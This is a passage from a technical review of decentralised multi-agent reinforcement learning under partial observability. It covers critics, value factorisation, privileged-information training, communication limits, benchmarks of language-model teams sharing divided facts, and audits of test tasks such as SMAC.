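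In most of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues tried, critics that used one agent's history performed about as well as critics that used all agents' histories. But in the tiger problem, agents trained with the joint-history critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, which gives an average reward of −15, and independent learners did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to variance. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 also reduced performance more with the joint-history critic than with the single-history critic.

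State critics did best in most of the StarCraft battles, where information about distant units rarely affects what an agent should do. In a box-moving task, two agents could push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100. Only the state critic led them to the far target, so an error in the critic can occasionally help agents escape a poor solution. The critic that used both state and histories had a clear advantage in a predator–prey task. Lyu and colleagues recommend this combined critic as the default for an unfamiliar problem, and critics that use only each agent's own history where central training is impractical.

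### Learning from the best joint actions

A central critic can also penalise an agent for its teammate's mistake. If agent 1 plays its first action in the Climb Game and agent 2 plays its second, the score of −30 makes agent 1 less likely to repeat its first action, even though that action is part of the best joint action. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) addresses this by sampling many joint actions from the current policies, keeping those that the critic scores highest, and making only those more likely. In the Climb Game, an accurate critic would then discard the joint action that scores −30 and keep the one that scores 11.

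When observations are insufficient, this selection is safe only with a suitable critic. In the guessing game, an unrestricted critic would score the expert's joint action highest for each pair of bits. Agents trained on those actions would in effect copy the expert and learn the averaged policy that wins a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues use a restricted critic, which combines one score per agent so that raising any agent's score never lowers the total. The highest-scoring joint action then consists of each agent's own highest-scoring action, which depends only on that agent's history.

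### Value factorisation

This restriction comes from *value factorisation*, in which the team learns a joint value made up of one *utility* $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ per agent. Training uses the joint value, and afterwards each agent picks the action with its own highest utility. For this to work, the agents' separate choices must form the best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q(h, a) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\right).$$

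Researchers call this requirement Individual-Global-Max. Value decomposition networks (VDN) meet it by adding the utilities:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

QMIX allows any mixing function $f_s$ that never decreases when a utility rises. A neural network sets the weights of this function from the state:

$$Q(h, s, a) = f_s\big(Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0.$$

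In the guessing game, the true joint value is 1 for the joint action $(x_2, x_1)$ and 0 for the others. Agent 1's best action therefore depends on $x_2$, but its utilities depend only on $x_1$ and its own action, so no set of utilities can meet the requirement for this joint value. If the agents explore at random, VDN's best fit gives every joint action a value of 1/4, so neither agent has a reason to prefer either bit. Adding the state to the mixing function doesn't help, because the state can change how much agent 1's utilities count, even down to nothing, but cannot reverse their order.

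The team can still learn to win with probability 1/2, the decentralised optimum, although the learned values misrepresent the joint value that a central controller would use. Once agent 2 names its own bit with probability $p$ above 1/2, agent 1 wins with probability $p/2$ by naming its own bit and $(1-p)/2$ by naming the opposite. Agent 1's utilities then favour naming its own bit, which strengthens agent 2's preference for doing the same.

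### Using the state in the mixing function

The original theory of these methods was about joint histories, but most implementations feed the state into the mixing function. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether this is sound. In general it might not be, because the action that maximises $Q(h, s, a)$ may be the one a state-seeing expert would choose. Agents that cannot see the state need the action that is best on average over the states they might be in:

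$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[Q(h, s, a)\right].$$

QMIX provably avoids the problem. Its mixing function never decreases when an agent's utility rises, so the same joint action is best in every state and therefore best on average. The proof extends to QPLEX, a more flexible method, but not to Weighted QMIX, which gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions. The existing analysis of Weighted QMIX assumes that the agents see the full state.

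QPLEX can in theory represent every joint value that meets the Individual-Global-Max requirement, but only if its mixing weights depend on the joint history. Practical versions use the state instead and lose this property. Marchesini and colleagues restore it with DuelMIX, which they tested on a box-pushing task on a 30 by 30 grid where each agent saw only the cell in front of it. With earlier methods, the two agents wandered until one pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, both went straight to small boxes and pushed them together, though they still left the large box that needs two agents.

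Marchesini and colleagues also replaced the state with random noise or zeros. The table gives average returns, after tuning, on one map of a lightweight StarCraft benchmark.

| Input to the mixing function | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| State | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Random noise | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

QMIX did slightly better with the state, while QPLEX did better without it. The comparison covers only one map, and the QPLEX runs that used the state had a standard error of 2.1, but the results give little reason to assume that these methods work because of the state.

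### Factorisation and coordination

Factorisation can also fail when every agent knows everything relevant. Fitted to the Climb Game under random play, VDN values the best pair of actions at −9.2 instead of 11, and the pair of third actions at 8.8 instead of 5. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why more flexible methods can get stuck too. In these methods, the joint action that currently looks best affects the next fit, for example by changing the weights on the errors. A joint action is a *stable point* if it still looks best after that fit.

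Training can settle on any stable point. Tao and colleagues find that for some reward tables, the optimum is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX, whatever its weighting constant. QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points. In ResQ, a related method, the optimum is the only stable point, but several fits are equally good and some favour another action, so training may reach the optimum and then move away from it.

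Their own method trains in rounds, and each round counts only improvements over the reward of the joint action chosen in the previous round. If the first round of the Climb Game settles on a joint action with a reward of 5, the rewards in the second round are 6 for the pair of first actions, 2 for the pair of second actions, 1 where agent 1 plays its third action and agent 2 its second, and 0 everywhere else, including where the penalty was −30. Under random play, the first action now has the highest average reward for both agents, so even VDN would choose the best pair.

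Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on predator–prey and StarCraft tasks. They analyse one joint history at a time, so their theory explains coordination failures like those in the Climb Game, but not the difficulty in the guessing game, where the same local history occurs in several joint histories that require different actions.

### Guarantees for learning with privileged information

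Cai and colleagues bound how much training learners need when they can see the state during training, which the results on critics and mixing functions do not do. They study both distillation, in which a student copies an expert that sees the state, and actor-critic learning with a critic that uses the state.

Distillation has no general guarantee, even with unlimited data. For any $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues construct a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which the distilled policy falls short of the best possible one by at least

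$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly observations distinguish between states, as in the work of Liu and Zhang. The shortfall can disappear at $\gamma = 1$, where each observation identifies the state.

This suggests a condition under which distillation is safe, the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must identify the initial state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. Equivalently, the student's full history always determines the current state. Cai and colleagues then train in two parts:

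1. An ordinary algorithm learns an expert policy that uses the state.
2. A second algorithm learns a decoder that works out each new state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation.

When deployed, the student runs the decoder step by step and plays the expert's action for the decoded state. If the probability that the decoder makes any mistake in an episode is at most $\varepsilon$, the student loses at most $H\varepsilon$ in expected reward. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial. The condition covers problems where the last $k$ observations and actions reveal the state, even if $k$ is large and unknown. Without access to the state in training, learning such problems can take a number of episodes exponential in $k$.

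A team can safely copy an expert that sees the state if each agent can decode the state from its own information, including anything the agents share. The team then has no value gap, since each agent can work out everything the expert would know. If only the agents' pooled information reveals the state, computing even an approximate equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard. Seeing the state during training does not help, because the problem is hard even for a planner that knows the whole model. But safe copying does not always require each agent to decode the state, as the game of naming one's own bit shows.

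When histories leave the state uncertain, Cai and colleagues turn to actor-critic learning. The usual version updates the policy only for histories that occur in the sampled episodes. Under standard hardness assumptions, it then needs more than a polynomial number of episodes, even if the observations are informative. Their version first learns an approximate belief $b(z)$ from a window $z$ of recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy for every possible window, including those it has not encountered:

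$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\Big(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[Q(z, s, a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The critic uses the state, but the update averages its scores over the states the agent considers possible. This is what makes the number of episodes polynomial, although the computing time remains quasi-polynomial.

The corresponding multi-agent algorithm uses the coordinator's belief instead. Like Liu and Zhang's method, it requires suitable information sharing and guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

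In small single-agent tests, distillation had the highest average reward in all eight problems that met the deterministic filter condition, though often by less than the variation between runs. In one, its average reward was 7.26, compared with 7.10 for the belief-weighted method and 6.41 for ordinary actor-critic learning with a state-based critic. On random problems that did not meet the condition, methods that weight the critic by a belief did best. A designer with a simulator could therefore first check how well each agent's history predicts the state. If the prediction is nearly perfect, distillation is safe and takes little compute. Otherwise, learning from reward is better, with a critic that accounts for the agents' information.

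### The ceiling on what training can achieve

All of these methods produce a decentralised policy, whatever information they use during training, so the policy's value cannot exceed the decentralised optimum $V_{\text{dec}}$. Training with central information can bring a team closer to that optimum.

How much better training can raise the reward depends on the task. In the Climb Game the agents lack no information, so better training could raise their reward from 5 to 11. In the version of the guessing game that Lyu and colleagues use, better training cannot help. Each correct answer adds 5 and each wrong one subtracts 5, and an agent that cannot see its partner's bit is right half the time whatever it does, so every decentralised policy earns 0 on average. A controller that sees both bits earns 10. In the standard tiger problem with three steps, training could at best bring the team to 5.2.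 To get any closer to the pooled-observation expert's 13.0, the agents would need some information about each other's sounds during play.

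## What communication and inference can restore

Messages can let a team do better than its decentralised optimum, because they change what each agent knows when it acts. Lin and colleagues prove that agents can copy a central expert perfectly if the messages each agent receives differ whenever two situations look the same to it but the expert chooses differently.

Like their definition of the problem, the printed theorem compares whole joint actions, so it can require messages that nobody needs. The corrected condition compares only the receiver's own action. Let $m_i(h_{-i})$ be everything the others tell agent $i$. For every agent $i$, and any two joint histories that can occur under the expert and contain the same $h_i$,

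$$\pi_i^*(h_i, h_{-i}) \neq \pi_i^*(h_i, \tilde{h}_{-i}) \;\Longrightarrow\; m_i(h_{-i}) \neq m_i(\tilde{h}_{-i}).$$

The corrected condition is sufficient because, when it holds, each combination of history and message determines exactly one action, which the agent can look up. It is also necessary because, when it fails, the agent has the same information in two situations that require different actions.

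### What the messages must contain

A message that meets this condition can be much shorter than a full report. Suppose a robot can distinguish 1,024 situations in its part of an office, and the expert uses this information only to decide whether a second robot should come and help lift a bin. A full report takes ten bits, but one bit is enough to tell the second robot whether to come.

With one sender and one receiver, the long-run average number of bits per decision can be lower still. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023), the receiver can recover the best actions without loss if the sender's bit rate exceeds the entropy rate of those actions, however complicated the state is. If the second robot should come one time in ten, independently each time, the entropy rate is about 0.47 bits per decision. To get close to this rate, the sender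 has to encode many decisions together, which is impossible if the receiver must act on each one immediately.

The theorem treats whatever agent $i$ hears as a single function of everyone else's observations, but several senders may need more bits than one sender that knows everything they know. For example, suppose agent $i$'s action depends on whether two teammates' bits are equal. A sender that knew both bits could send one bit to say whether they match, but teammates who each know only their own bit must both send it.

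A sender also may not know what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that has a manual with $K$ yes-or-no entries and another that knows which entry matters. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it needs a different message for every possible manual, which takes $K$ bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes about $\log_2 K$ bits and the answer takes one. For 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

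Agents can also send the wrong kind of information. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely and independent, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but can determine whether the types match if they exchange the connector types instead. In the tiger problem, however, exchanging estimates would be enough, because an agent's estimate after listening reveals which side it heard.

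Chu and Shen tested language models on a larger version of the connector task that added capacity and temperature. A fixed formula that combined the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the agents' specifications and made the final decision was right in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so the errors in their cases came from what the messages left out.

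### Imperfect copies and the choice of whom to hear

If the channel is too narrow for a perfect copy, rate-distortion theory describes how close a copy can get. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines its central question as how few bits are needed to reconstruct something to within a given error. Dobbe and colleagues derive their limit on copying errors from this theory. In bits, the limit on agent $i$'s squared error in the Gaussian case is

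$$\sigma_i^2\, 2^{-2I_i},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the expert's action for agent $i$, and $I_i$ is the number of bits that the agent's information carries about that action. Each additional bit reduces the smallest possible error to a quarter, so three bits can reduce it to less than 2% of its original value.

Dobbe and colleagues also use the theory to choose whom an agent should hear from. If agent $i$ can observe $k$ other nodes in a network, the best set $S$ is the one that maximises

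$$I(A_i;\, x_i, x_S),$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's own measurement and $x_S$ are the measurements of the chosen nodes. This gives the lowest limit on error, though a particular learning method may not reach it. In a simulated example with ten measurements, the best one to add was strongly correlated with the expert's action but only weakly correlated with what the agent already saw.

A method for choosing which teammates an agent should hear from has to evaluate whole sets of teammates. If the expert's action depends on whether two teammates' bits are equal, either bit alone gives the agent no information about that action, so a method that adds one teammate at a time would have no basis for adding the first.

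In some tasks, local observations are nearly sufficient, so communication can restore little. Dobbe and colleagues simulated an electricity network with 129 nodes, 53 of which had controllable devices. Each device acted on local measurements alone, following a rule fitted to a central solution. The result was 0.15% worse than the central optimum on average and 1.6% worse at most. On a smaller network, their rule for choosing which nodes to receive data from reduced the error in reproducing the central solution more than random choices did on average.

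The rule can also recommend messages that do not increase the team's reward. In the matching game, it would recommend that agent 2 receive messages from agent 1, although the team can already earn the maximum reward without them.

### The value and price of a message

In the guessing game, a one-way message adds nothing, but one bit in each direction raises the team's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. If each message arrives with probability $q$, independently of the other, the best possible chance is

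$$\frac{1 + q^2}{2},$$

because the team gains only when both messages arrive. With $q = 0.5$, messages raise the chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.625.

In the two-step tiger problem, by contrast, both agents can listen and agent 1 can then tell agent 2 what it heard. If both then open the door opposite agent 1's sound, they earn $0.85(20) - 0.15(50) = 9.5$ on average, or 7.5 after subtracting 2 for listening. Agent 2 does best to ignore its own sound. If it heard the tiger on the other side, agent 1 doesn't know this and will open the door it chose anyway, and opening the same door loses less on average than letting agent 1 open it alone.

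| Messages | Guessing game | Two-step tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| One bit from agent 1 to agent 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| One bit in each direction | 1 | 10.8 |

In the tiger problem, the full exchange is worth 14.8 in reward to the team, which is the amount it loses when the agents can't communicate. The first message accounts for 11.5 of this because it gives the agents a shared basis for choosing the same door. The reply adds only 3.3, because it lets them detect when their evidence conflicts.

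If each bit sent subtracts the same penalty from the team's reward, the tiger team should send two bits when the penalty is below 3.3, one when it is between 3.3 and 11.5, and none when it is higher. In the guessing game, the team should send both bits if the penalty is below 0.25 and otherwise neither, so a planner that considered one message at a time would never find the two-bit exchange.

In Pynadath and Tambe's model of a team problem, the agents first choose messages at each step, then update what they know and choose actions. The total reward includes a penalty for the messages. Goldman and Zilberstein's version has a null message with no penalty, so silence can convey information without reducing the reward. The tiger agents could agree to send a message only after hearing "left", so that silence means "right". Each agent would then incur the penalty half as often, on average, as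 if it reported every observation. The convention depends on a reliable channel, because a lost message would look like silence.

In both models, the team has to plan when to communicate as well as what to do, and the worst case is still as hard as it is without messages.

### Learning to send and to interpret

Agents that learn a code from experience have a further problem, because a message is useful only if the sender and the receiver use it in compatible ways. Suppose a sender sees a fair bit and sends one bit to a receiver, which must name the bit the sender saw. Let the message match the sender's bit with probability $(1+s)/2$, and let the answer match the message with probability $(1+r)/2$. The answer is then correct with probability

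$$\frac{1 + sr}{2}.$$

If both agents start at random, $s$ and $r$ are zero, and changing only one of them has no effect. Neither agent has a reason to change first, because the receiver ignores the messages and the messages are random. There are also two equally good codes, $s = r = 1$ and $s = r = -1$. If the sender switches codes after the receiver has learned the first one, the answer goes from always right to always wrong.

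In the guessing game, the team benefits only once two codes work. Agents that have learned to name their own bits already win half the time, but if one starts to follow a message its partner has not yet learned to use, the team's chance of winning falls to a quarter.

Lin and colleagues make the sender's task easier by training it from the receiver's errors. They treat the two agents as one neural network connected by the message. The training algorithm compares the receiver's action with the expert's and adjusts both the receiver's weights and the weights that produced the message. The sender thus learns how a different message would have changed the error, without relying on trial and reward. The correction is still weak if the receiver's action barely depends on the message.

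The message is based on the sender's previous observation, so its information is one step old. This does little harm when a goal stays the same throughout an episode, but it can matter when the relevant facts change quickly.

One of their tasks resembles the guessing game. Two agents must each reach one of three landmarks, and only the other agent can see which one. There are ten possible messages, more than enough to identify a landmark. But the reward depends on the sum of the agents' distances from their landmarks, so a helpful message from one agent improves the reward even if the other's message doesn't help. This should make learning easier than in the guessing game, where the team needs both messages to help.

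In some methods, agents exchange internal representations instead of explicit messages. In *SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), each agent encodes its observation as a list of numbers, and the network combines these lists before the agents choose their actions. The weight an agent gives to a teammate's list depends on both agents' situations. SACHI matched or beat the best of twelve other methods on each of five tasks.

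The paper describes SACHI's execution as decentralised, with no explicit communication at run time. However, each agent's action depends on its teammates' current encodings, so the agents must exchange information at every step. SACHI therefore has information that a decentralised policy lacks, and comparing it with methods without this exchange partly measures the value of that information.

### Inferring the state from what an agent already has

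Agents that cannot communicate can use memory and inference instead. An agent's past observations may reveal things that its latest observation does not, as when a second sound makes it surer of the tiger's position. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to reconstruct the full state from such information.

A method that predicts a single state can go wrong when several very different states fit the same observations. It may settle on one of them or average them into a state that could not occur. GlobeDiff instead learns a probability distribution over possible states and draws from it. It works as follows:

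1. During training, the program adds random noise to true states, and a neural network learns to remove it, given the information $x$ that an agent will have. A second input, $z$, helps the network distinguish between states that fit the same $x$.
2. Another network learns to draw a suitable $z$ from $x$ alone, since the true state will not be available later.
3. When the agent acts, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, which produces a plausible state. The agent's policy then uses this state as if it were the true one.

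If an agent's observations are rich, the information $x$ is its own recent history. Otherwise, the agents communicate and $x$ contains all their current observations. GlobeDiff is then also a communication method, so inference alone does not explain its results. Yang and colleagues tested GlobeDiff on partially observable StarCraft battles, with three random seeds per method, and report that it outperformed other ways of inferring the state.

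Their error bound shows what remains uncertain. If $\hat{s}$ is the generated state and $s$ the true one,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2\right] \leq 2W_2^2 + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x),$$

where $W_2$ measures the distance between the learned distribution and the correct one. Better training can reduce the first term to zero. The second depends only on how much $x$ leaves open, and the only way to reduce it is to give the agent more information.

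In the guessing game, a perfect model would assign equal probability to agent 1's partner having a 0 or a 1. If the agents each drew a bit from this distribution and named it, they would behave like the sampled copy and win only a quarter of the time.

To save computation, Yang and colleagues train the policy on the true state and switch to the inferred state only when the agents act. In the tiger problem, agents trained this way would never listen, and they would do as badly as students that copy the state-seeing expert. Inference can recover what an agent's history and messages imply, but not what the agent would have learned by listening, and a policy that treats the inferred state as the true one gives the agent no reason to listen.

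### Language-model teams with divided facts

In the worked examples, the agents know what their teammates might have seen and agree beforehand on what each message means. Teams of language-model agents often have no such agreement, but they share a rich language and could tell each other everything.

Psychologists study the same situation in people through *hidden-profile* tasks. Everyone in a group receives some shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member has private facts that, pooled across the group, point to the right one. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that across 65 studies, groups discussed shared facts substantially more than private ones and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

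Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose among three destinations. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does so alone. Two other private facts together rule out the tunnel to East Town. The agents do not know that they have received different information.

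Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% when the facts were divided among them, before any discussion.

Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, teams with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time on average after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% for teams and 98.1% for single agents. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, at 75 percentage points, so a model's skill at solving the tasks as a single agent did not reliably lead to good teamwork.

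People had a similar difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who were given all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%. Instructing the GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy only to 46.7%.

Further tests on 18 tasks separated the sharing of facts from their use.

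| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents must share one or two facts and question the favourite before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The program adds all of each agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These tasks seem to have been among the harder ones for ordinary discussion, since Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% on the whole benchmark. But the last row shows that both models could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not mentioning them in the discussion.

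### Newer models and better protocols

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used the same benchmark with twelve models, including DeepSeek-v4, and added a controller that tracks the discussion and decides the next step. It can ask an agent for a fact nobody has mentioned, call on an agent that has said little, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, or challenge the leading answer. The last column gives results for a controller that follows fixed rules.

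| Model | Divided facts, agents speak in turn | All facts, no discussion | Divided facts, controlled discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 63.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 38.4% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |

The newer DeepSeek models did better than most of the others in ordinary discussion, but their accuracy still fell by more than 50 percentage points when the facts were divided. Controlled discussion removed this gap and produced higher accuracy than giving every agent all the facts, which is possible because the agents with all the facts did not discuss them. It also used more computation, since the program tries several possible messages before keeping one. The accuracies under controlled discussion are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, so the comparison may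 not be exact.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *TeamGym*: contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts needed for the right decision. They gave all of these facts to one model, or one fact to each agent in a team whose coordinator questioned the agents and then decided. Across eight models and twelve collections of problems, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in longer documents.

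GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, lost less. Its average over the twelve collections fell about 15 points, from 93.6% to 78.4%. The loss was 9 points in law, finance and medicine, but 47 in the two software collections. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because Park and colleagues included only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts.

Not all of the measured loss comes from poor sharing. On questions about merger agreements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96.7% alone to 3.3% in a team. The success rate is a strict measure of the whole process, so a team can also fail by never producing a valid decision.

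*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests still newer models. Patients call a fully booked clinic with urgent problems. A call succeeds if the patient gets an appointment in time and the patient who loses that slot gets another. In the team version, each caller has a separate agent and the agents can message each other, while in the other, a single coordinator handles every call. The facts that show a patient's urgency arrive either in one call or across two to five calls.

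| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts widened the gap from 4 to about 36 percentage points. For Opus 5, the gap widened only from 12 to about 14 points. In 57% of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team missed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts by its last action but didn't make the booking. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator had reached 84.3% without these instructions. The agents serve different patients, so they are not purely a team with one shared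 goal.

Newer models do better on some of these tests, but the improvement is uneven. The studies use different tasks and discussion rules, and none covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

### When more communication does not help

Longer messages help only up to a point. In two of the legal collections that Park and colleagues used, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

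Irrelevant messages can make decisions worse. In a set of tax problems, some agents had long documents but none of the necessary facts. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages, left the useful ones unchanged, and had the model decide again, success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%.

Chu and Shen's manual task shows that the order of messages and how much the receiving model reasons both matter. With a limit of 64 tokens, teams that began with a question answered all 100 cases correctly, while teams in which the manual's holder sent as many entries as would fit answered 74. A compact code removed this advantage for manuals of up to 64 entries, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the whole manual still fitted, but the receiving model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, compared with all 25 when it had more room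 to reason.

Language models can also learn to share more information. In one HiddenBench case from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), four agents choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two of them never mention their private facts, and the team picks a building that has lost half its roof. After training, one agent uses a teammate's report of a broken generator and ends up recommending the right site.

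Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based only on the quality of the team's final decision. On new finance problems with four agents, its average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In one of the three training runs, the share of these problems in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, although the reward did not depend on participation.

In a separate experiment, agents and a coordinator trained on one type of contract were tested on another. After training, the coordinator questioned every agent in all 26 new problems, up from 20 before, but the team's score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

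## Whether standard test tasks contain the problem

Agents that remember nothing, or barely use what they see, do well on many of the benchmarks researchers use to compare learning methods, even though they should do badly if local observations are so often insufficient.

A task can hide much of the state without making decentralised control harder. A hidden fact does no harm if it never changes the best action, or if each agent can infer it from its own observations. If no agent ever observes the fact, the team may lose reward, but sharing observations would not help. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) call partial observability *meaningful* only when one agent observes something that is relevant to another's choice and that the other neither knows nor can infer. Even then, the team may lose nothing. In the matching game, for example, the team can win every time by always naming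 0.

### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles, called maps, from the computer game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent, sees only what is within range and cannot send messages. Each map always begins with the same units in the same places, and little of what happens afterwards is random.

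If chance played no part, the team could plan a fixed sequence of actions and do just as well without observing anything. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained agents that saw only their own identity and the time step. With the MAPPO algorithm, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, and on others they won often but less frequently. MAPPO and QMIX both failed to learn a good policy from these inputs alone on only four maps.

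Where observations did matter, teammates usually saw much the same things, because units started close together and could see further than they could shoot. A unit could move towards an enemy and attack it without information from the others.

The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions, and bases sight and attack ranges on the actual game's. Agents that saw only the time step could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Agents in SMACv2 therefore have to observe the battle, but they may still not need information that only a teammate can see.

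Ellis and colleagues test that separately in a variant called the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For every other agent, a single random draw determines whether it can also see that enemy when in range. With probability $1-p$, it cannot do so for the rest of the battle. Changing $p$ alters what the agents can see but not the battle itself. At $p=1$, trained teams nearly solved the task in several cases, while at $p=0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates.

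This difference became clear only after two other changes. The usual interface gives each agent a list of the attacks currently possible, and with that list there was little difference between $p=0$ and $p=1$. Such lists can reveal hidden facts in other benchmarks too. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) emptied every observation in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks for language agents, but left the list of permitted actions. A trained model still completed 75% of new tasks.

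The other change gave the team six units against five. Ellis and colleagues believe that in even battles the agents struggled so much with basic problems that the choice of target made little difference. If so, a real loss from missing information can go undetected until agents learn the rest of the task well enough.

Learning methods now win most battles on the original SMAC maps. *MAGIC* (2026) reports win rates of 94.1% for MAPPO and 97.8% for its own method on 3s5z, a map where agents that observed only the time step had matched agents that could see the battle. On a SMACv2 map with five units a side, the same methods win 47.5% and 66.5% of battles. Varied armies and starting positions also make these battles harder to learn, so the lower win rates do not show how much worse the team performs because its observations are divided among the agents.

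### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues examined 37 scenarios from seven suites. The particle environments include the speaker-listener task. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC and includes both original and SMACv2-style maps. In MaBrax, separate agents control different parts of a simulated robot's body. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two versions of Overcooked, cooks prepare and deliver dishes together.

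The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and IPPO, which gives each agent its own. With each algorithm, they trained agents with and without memory, ten times per scenario, and then applied four tests. Below, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, $h_i$ is its history including that observation, and $h_i^-$ is its history up to the previous step. $A_i$ is now the action of a trained agent rather than an expert.

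- **Memory use.** Agents with memory must earn significantly more than agents without it. Their actions must also depend on the past beyond what the current observation explains, as measured by $I(h_i^-; A_i \mid o_i)$.
- **Private information flow.** Agent $j$'s history must help predict agent $i$'s action beyond agent $i$'s own history: $I(h_j; A_i \mid h_i)$.
- **Same-step coupling.** The two agents' simultaneous actions must depend on each other beyond what their current observations explain: $I(A_i; A_j \mid o_i, o_j)$.
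- **Influence over time.** Agent $j$'s past must help predict agent $i$'s next action beyond agent $i$'s own past. This is the average of $I(h_j^-; A_i \mid h_i^-)$ over the episode.

Dividing each measure by the uncertainty it could have explained gives a share between 0 and 1. To pass, a value must exceed the average obtained after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode. For the last three tests, a scenario passes if any agent passes under any combination of algorithm and memory. The table shows how many scenarios passed.

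| Suite | Scenarios | Memory use | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
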